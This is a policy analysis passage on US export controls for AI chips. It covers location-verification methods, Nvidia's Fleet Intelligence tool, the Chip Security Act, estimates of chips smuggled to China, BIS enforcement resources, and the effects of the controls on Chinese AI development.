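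The secret key is a weak point because someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their 2026 prototype recognised chips it had already fingerprinted with up to 100 per cent accuracy. That is promising, but a working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, even as they age.

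Firmware, the basic software that controls a chip's hardware, needs protection too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have a safeguard against reinstalling older firmware, but that the current version is probably not secure enough. Stronger protection may therefore require new chips.

### The Georgetown study

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judge each method by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. An owner's declaration, for example, is easy to repeat but hard to verify.

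The study rates signal timing and physical inspections as the best methods. It considers timing more robust than other ways of estimating position, and also more robust than inventory tools, video inspections and mail-in inspections. It recommends a central timing system, with inspectors following up on the leads it produces.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In a companion analysis, CSET found timing more cost-effective than inspections, and timing scales better as the number of chips grows. If, for example, 500 landmarks each cost $20,000 a year to run, the annual total would be $10 million, or $10 a chip for a million chips. Doubling the number of chips would add little to that bill but could nearly double the inspectors' work. Investigating failed checks would cost extra, probably more than the landmarks themselves.

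The study gives as much weight to who runs the system as to the technology. It calls for a single body to keep track of where each chip should be and to report when it is somewhere else, even if the chip has had several owners. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET recommends having a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker that runs its own checks has to decide whether to report a customer it wants more orders from.

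CSET would let companies try different methods at first. BIS could then require the best one or leave the choice open. CSET warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, a much more modest aim than stopping diversion.

Timing cannot locate a chip in a box, because the chip cannot reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the method does not work during shipping and storage, which is when smugglers move chips. If Reuters' sources are right about the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, no landmark could have found them there.

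False alarms are another problem. If a landmark system checked 100,000 chips every day and one in 1,000 failed for innocent reasons, BIS would get 100 alerts a day. It could not send an inspector to each. But diverted servers tend to disappear in batches, so 60 machines from one order that stop responding in the same week are a far better lead than 60 scattered failures.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

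In December 2025, Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that customers install the Fleet Intelligence software themselves. Besides tracking inventory, the software estimates a chip's location by measuring the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. It also uses the chips' confidential computing features, which are security functions built into the hardware. Its location estimates are about as accurate as those of other internet-based location services.

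On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would make some AI cloud companies outside the United States use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would verify the location and identity of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. BIS approved almost nine times as many chips for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026.

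The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia did not name any, but Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that the requirement could affect IREN of Australia and Nebius of the Netherlands. Shares in both rose about 9 per cent after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the requirement to drive customers away.

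Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has created the post of chief compliance officer and is considering outside candidates. The compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, while the chief security officer and a new vice president for national security risk assessments will report directly to Huang. Having the compliance officer report to the board could matter in a case like Megaspeed's, in which the chief executive had a personal interest.

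The tracking requirement covers the customers who are easiest to track, established neoclouds with a building, staff and a public reputation. Hao Global, the shell company in the Texas case, would never have installed the software. For buyers like that, Nvidia would have to set a date by which each delivered server must report, and treat a missed report as a warning.

A location check could have made a difference in the Taiwan case, because Super Micro delivered the servers in two batches about two months apart. If Nvidia had required the first batch to report from the promised data centre within 30 days, and it had not, Nvidia would have had good reason to stop the second. An honest start-up may miss such a deadline because its electricity supply is late, but an inspector can then visit to confirm that the servers are there.

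### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence voluntarily and can change it. The Chip Security Act would apply to every American designer of AI chips for data centres, including AMD. Republican Senator Tom Cotton proposed it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House.

The bill has changed considerably since then. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lawmakers extended the deadline for requiring location checks from 180 days to one year. The fullest version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House's defence bill in June 2026. It accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

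- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular declarations by a company with American headquarters, its subsidiary or another reliable body, if the American company verifiably keeps secure control of the chips;
- signal timing through a trusted landmark;
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The commerce secretary may require different methods for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company could rely on declarations for its own data centre in Frankfurt, while an unknown operator in a riskier country would have to accept timing checks and audits. This is a sensible way to save money, but it would also add to the advantage that the exemption in the November 2026 rule already gives American companies abroad over local competitors.

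Assuming that the June deadlines survive and the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026, the timetable would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the methods, their costs and a plan | 210 days | late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | late September 2027 |
| Final rule | 1 year | end of December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger methods | 2 years | end of December 2028 |

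The secretary could then take up to two more years to require the stronger methods. The main requirement applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it would not automatically cover chips already abroad that stay where they are. But the secretary could verify the location and ownership of any exported chip, and keep a register of where each one is and who uses it. Exporters, distributors and others in the supply chain would have to provide the information. A register like this would help solve the problem Nvidia had with Megaspeed, which imported far more chips than Nvidia had seen in Megaspeed's data centres.

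The duty to report problems is weaker than it once was. In August 2025 the version before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required BIS to make everyone with an export licence for these chips report problems. Under the June 2026 text, BIS "may" include a reporting duty in its final rule. If it does, a company would have to report when a check still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, and when there is evidence of tampering. This is a good trigger because the company would not have to find the chip in China first.

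A failed check would also be a red flag for the next sale to the same buyer, so a company that chooses to track its chips takes on a legal risk that competitors avoid by not tracking theirs. Requiring the whole industry to track chips would remove that disadvantage.

The June text exempts gaming cards, ordinary central processors, chips in the United States, and foundries that make other companies' designs. The secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if existing powers could not deal with foreign competitors' chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

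The bill has met very little opposition in Congress. American Compass, a conservative think tank, records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott's approval on 3 December cleared it and the AI OVERWATCH Act for the final defence bill, which has yet to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who said the measure had changed very little.

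### Feasibility, security and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, as Infobae reports.

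Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only source for these conversations, so his story alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's own product is stronger evidence, because a company that uses Fleet Intelligence to verify the location of chips for government audits can hardly claim that location checks are impossible. It is still unclear how well the checks work against a determined smuggler. Nvidia's tool does not settle this, because its first users are mostly customers with nothing to hide.

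Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Context does matter, but that is a reason to check customers as well, as the November 2026 rule requires. The Act does not need real-time tracking. If chips were required to report their location, a weekly report of which country each one is in would be enough to expose most of the alleged shipments to China.

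The security objection is stronger. Any function that communicates with an outside server gives attackers something new to study, and a register of the world's AI chips would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Careful design can reduce these risks. A chip needs only to sign a number, which reveals nothing about its owner's work, and the register can be kept apart from the landmarks. Under the June text, the secretary must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing the stronger methods, but that does not guarantee a secure product.

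Foreign customers may also fear that a location check is the first step towards remote control. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, says the Act explicitly forbids such features. This overstates the June text, which does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch but does not ban one outright either, and leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

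Customers have a further reason to worry because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year. It would require advanced chips to confirm that they have a valid licence before they can connect. A buyer in Paris or Riyadh might accept a monthly location check but still refuse hardware that the US government could disable.

Location checks could make sales easier. The June text calls for the secretary to consider looser export controls for chips with such checks, and supporters argue that American companies could then sell to Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear of diversion. In June 2026 a group of companies rejected the claim that the Act would hurt sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Faster approval may make regular checks worthwhile for a Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence for every advanced chip.

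### China's suspicion of tracking

Chinese officials objected to tracking before Nvidia announced any tool for it. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

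Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator's statement contained no technical evidence. But the fear of a remote shutdown had a source in American policy research. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* discussed the possibility of regulators one day remotely locking or slowing down chips in restricted places, if manufacturers added the necessary controls. This was a proposal for future hardware and did not describe the H20.

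The dispute affects lawful sales as well as smuggling. The June text covers any export of a data centre AI chip, which on its face includes H200s licensed for China. Beijing already limits purchases of these chips, and an American location check would give it another reason to steer companies towards Huawei.

Timing would also do little to help police those sales. The licence names a buyer, so BIS would need to know whether a chip was in Tencent's data centre or at a military university, and both are in China. China is unlikely to let an American contractor run landmarks near its data centres. A landmark in Seoul would be about 950 km from Beijing and more than 1,600 km from Xi'an, but ordinary network delays could still make it impossible to tell which city a chip was in.

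## How many restricted chips reach China, and what the controls achieve

Nobody has a full count of the restricted chips that have reached China. Court cases document a few networks, and researchers estimate the rest from prices, trade records and assumptions about how often smugglers get caught.

### The main estimates

A June 2025 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, provides the early benchmark. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. They used news reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). Among sellers who gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. These figures implied a total stock of roughly 100,000 H100s.

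A simple count treats an A100 and a B200 alike, although the B200 has about seven times the TPP. Later studies therefore use H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 15,832 TPP each, the central figure is about 10.4 billion TPP. Epoch AI combined two calculations:

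- For diversion, it listed alleged cases totalling about 282,000 H100e, reduced the figure for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The median was 530,000.
- For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median was 700,000.

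Estimates of how many chips are diverted to China depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent. If known cases brought 130,000 H100 equivalents into China, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.3 million at 10 per cent, and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates.

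Two disputed cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the listed total. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI subtracted the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia had seen from the 136,000 the company had imported, which left about 50,000 missing. Nvidia later found some Megaspeed chips in separate warehouses, so the number missing was lower than that. The model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China.

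*Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a larger estimate that SemiAnalysis made in November 2026 with a model that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware rated at more than 1.5 gigawatts in total has reached China. The article divides this by the power rating of a single chip and gets about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. But an eight-chip H200 server uses up to about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 1,300 watts per chip. If SemiAnalysis counted the power of whole servers, its figure would mean about 1.2 million H200s, within Epoch AI's range.

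| Estimate | Period | Method | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | news reports, market listings | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | projection from the CNAS figure | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | alleged cases, resale market | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | up to 2026 | model of production and destinations | over 1.5 gigawatts | none published |

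The agreement between the first three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers in China. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes a further estimate of about two million chips to Epoch AI, but the figure in Epoch AI's own report is 466,000.

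### Why other totals are so different

Prosecutions give the best detail on individual shipments, but they cover only smugglers investigators caught. GZERO Media counts roughly six American cases. Figures from prosecutions can also overstate the flow, because a defendant may be innocent or some of the chips may never have arrived.

Trade statistics can reveal shipments that no investigator has noticed. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e of the servers in the Super Micro case. Such gaps can also arise from lawful trade, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries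 record where they sent them. A server made in Malaysia and lawfully shipped through Hong Kong could therefore appear only in the Chinese figures. Trade data also miss goods with false customs codes, and this comparison doesn't cover smuggling routes outside Malaysia.

Contracts are better evidence than market listings, which miss private deals and may count the same stock twice or advertise chips the seller doesn't have. The Financial Times used contracts to trace $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips sold in China within three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100 equivalents. That rate would bring 176,000 in a full year, a little over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, but the reporters saw only some of the sellers.

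The smallest total by far comes from Chinese tenders. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. Tenders are useful for blacklisting because they name the actual buyers. But internet companies don't have to publish their tenders, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

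### How much of China's capacity this is

Epoch AI says the alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing capacity that China had imported legally or produced itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of roughly 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would make up about 35 per cent of China's total if they amounted to 660,000 H100e, about a fifth at the low end of Epoch AI's range, and more than half at the high end.

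Before the April 2025 restriction, China spent nearly $18 billion on H20s, Nvidia's main legal product for the country. Their combined processing performance equaled that of only about 220,000 H100s. On the central estimate, smuggled chips provided three times as much, although the H20's strong memory makes the gap smaller for running models.

None of these figures includes chips rented abroad. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. If he is right, the November 2026 rule on rentals could matter about as much as any BIS action at the border.

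### What BIS has to work with

BIS's enforcement unit had a budget of $122 million and 299 posts in the 2026 financial year, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Kessler told Congress that these resources were "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million and 669 posts. Torres (2026) reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* that the administration requested $450 million for the whole of BIS, up from $235 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e in 2025. At Super Micro's prices, these would have cost about $8.5 billion, some 70 times the enforcement budget, which also pays for cases about firearms, aircraft parts and drones.

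Kessler wants to raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Other counts are lower, probably because they cover fewer types of jobs. According to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, there were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, some responsible for several countries.

These officers do most of BIS's end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year. Officers stationed abroad did about 1,620 of them (about 88 per cent), up from just over 1,400 the year before. If there were only 11 of these officers, each averaged almost three checks a week. Only 54 checks took place before shipment, when BIS could still have stopped the goods from leaving.

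Government auditors found serious problems with the checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 checks on 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 financial year, or about one in 10,000. Most of those exports were probably harmless, so the ratio alone proves little. The unfinished checks are more worrying. Of 642 checks approved over five years, 99 were still open in BIS's records, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese parties on a watch list after checks with unsatisfactory results. BIS's managers learned of the missing and overdue checks only from the audit.

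More money may not fix such failures. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS's funded posts rose from 403 to 585 over 12 years but the agency had no long-term staffing plan. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees have left within 18 months, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The site also cites a report in The Atlantic that BIS agents had to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the department attributed to threats against him.

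CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites unnamed officials who say that 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips stalled inside the Commerce Department in 2025, and that frustrated investigators began taking leads to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called any claim of interference "completely false". If the officials are right, the small number of prosecutions partly reflects decisions by the department's leaders, and Epoch AI's detection rate depends on both how much investigators knew and how much they could pursue.

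BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, up from $10 million in 2024, but Cadence's settlement over chip design tools accounts for 88 per cent of the 2025 total. The total is therefore a poor measure of the risk facing someone who smuggles servers.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

China has much less computing capacity than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. The controls cannot explain the whole difference, because American companies also have more money for AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

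Prices are better evidence that the controls hurt Chinese buyers. Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, and in another case chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. A company that pays double gets half as many chips for its budget, and would be unlikely to pay that much if it could buy enough elsewhere. The tripling of H200 server prices by October 2026 is further evidence, though Beijing's own limits on purchases probably contributed to it.

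Chinese developers have also complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge partly to training it with less computation than leading American developers used. The high prices support these statements, although a company may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker product.

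Even so, the controls have not kept the best chips from leading Chinese laboratories. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of the training hardware in the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Fernholz reports that DePue found signs of Blackwell chips in the most closely watched models, including DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. This method can indicate the type of chip but not where it was, and a laboratory could have legally rented Blackwells abroad.

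White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The same article cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek used thousands of chips that intermediaries had taken out of servers abroad and brought into China. If the report is true, the shipments were very probably illegal.

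A few thousand chips are enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is more than 300 times that number. The controls therefore cannot realistically stop China from building any one strong model, but they can limit how many experiments a laboratory runs, how large its biggest model is and how many customers it can serve. The prices suggest that these limits are considerable, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the delay in months.

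### Huang's argument about Chinese chip makers

Jensen Huang has long argued that the restrictions help Nvidia's Chinese competitors by giving them a market, and market shares support his argument. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, when Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing performance in China, at least on paper.

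Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, which cites the Financial Times. The headline of Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* gives the company a 60 per cent share of the market this year. That is probably too high, because $12 billion is only 57 per cent of the $21 billion that Morgan Stanley expects from Chinese suppliers alone. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 86 per cent of the market by 2030.

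The reply is that even a large share of an undersupplied market is a small number of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It used what it considered very aggressive assumptions, including 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later arrived at the same figure for that year. Huawei grew faster than most analysts had expected, but Epoch AI puts its 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia.

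Export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory account for much of the weakness in China's own AI chip production. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects its chips to be no denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade. For now, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026, of which half would use slower memory, 430,000 would use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and only about 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM. Washington could keep the equipment and memory controls even if it relaxed its limits on finished chips.

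Which of the two arguments is right depends on whether Huawei would make fewer chips if Nvidia could sell freely. It probably would not while memory limits its output and it can sell every chip it makes, so Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's capacity. Unsold Ascend chips whenever Nvidia's were available would point the other way, as would a lasting shift of developers to Huawei's software. DeepSeek's reported plan to train its next major model on Huawei chips could be an early sign of such a shift.

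Beijing's limits on buying the H20 and H200 also weaken Huang's case, because they suggest that Nvidia might not regain its old market share even if the US loosened its controls. The production figures support the controls for the next two years. Huang's argument is stronger for the years after 2028, when Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease and today's guaranteed orders may have paid for better factories.

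### What monitoring costs

No good public figure exists for what sellers spend on checking buyers or how many honest customers they lose. Nvidia announced a larger compliance programme in November (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), but neither Nvidia nor the big server makers publish what such work costs.

As a rough calculation, suppose Nvidia's customers outside the United States receive 2 million chips a year and checks cost $100 a chip, ten times the earlier illustration for signal timing alone. The checks would cost $200 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025. If the checks stopped half that number, each chip kept out of China would cost about $1,400, and if they stopped a tenth, about $7,100. Both figures are well below the roughly $40,000 price that Epoch AI gives for a B300.

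Delay could cost lawful buyers more than the checks themselves. BIS took 62 days on average to process a licence application in 2025. If a $40,000 chip is useful for four years, losing 62 days of use costs about $1,700. A Malaysian hospital or university bears that cost even if nobody would have diverted its chips. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so some buyers currently cannot get servers at all.

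Cheap checks on many chips therefore seem better value than long licence reviews for every buyer, provided they stop even a modest share of diversion. Nobody knows what share they would stop, because nobody has compared diversion among similar buyers with and without inspections, and a smuggler turned away by one seller may find another. BIS could begin to measure this by choosing some buyers for end-use checks at random, since checking only suspicious buyers cannot show how common diversion is among the rest.
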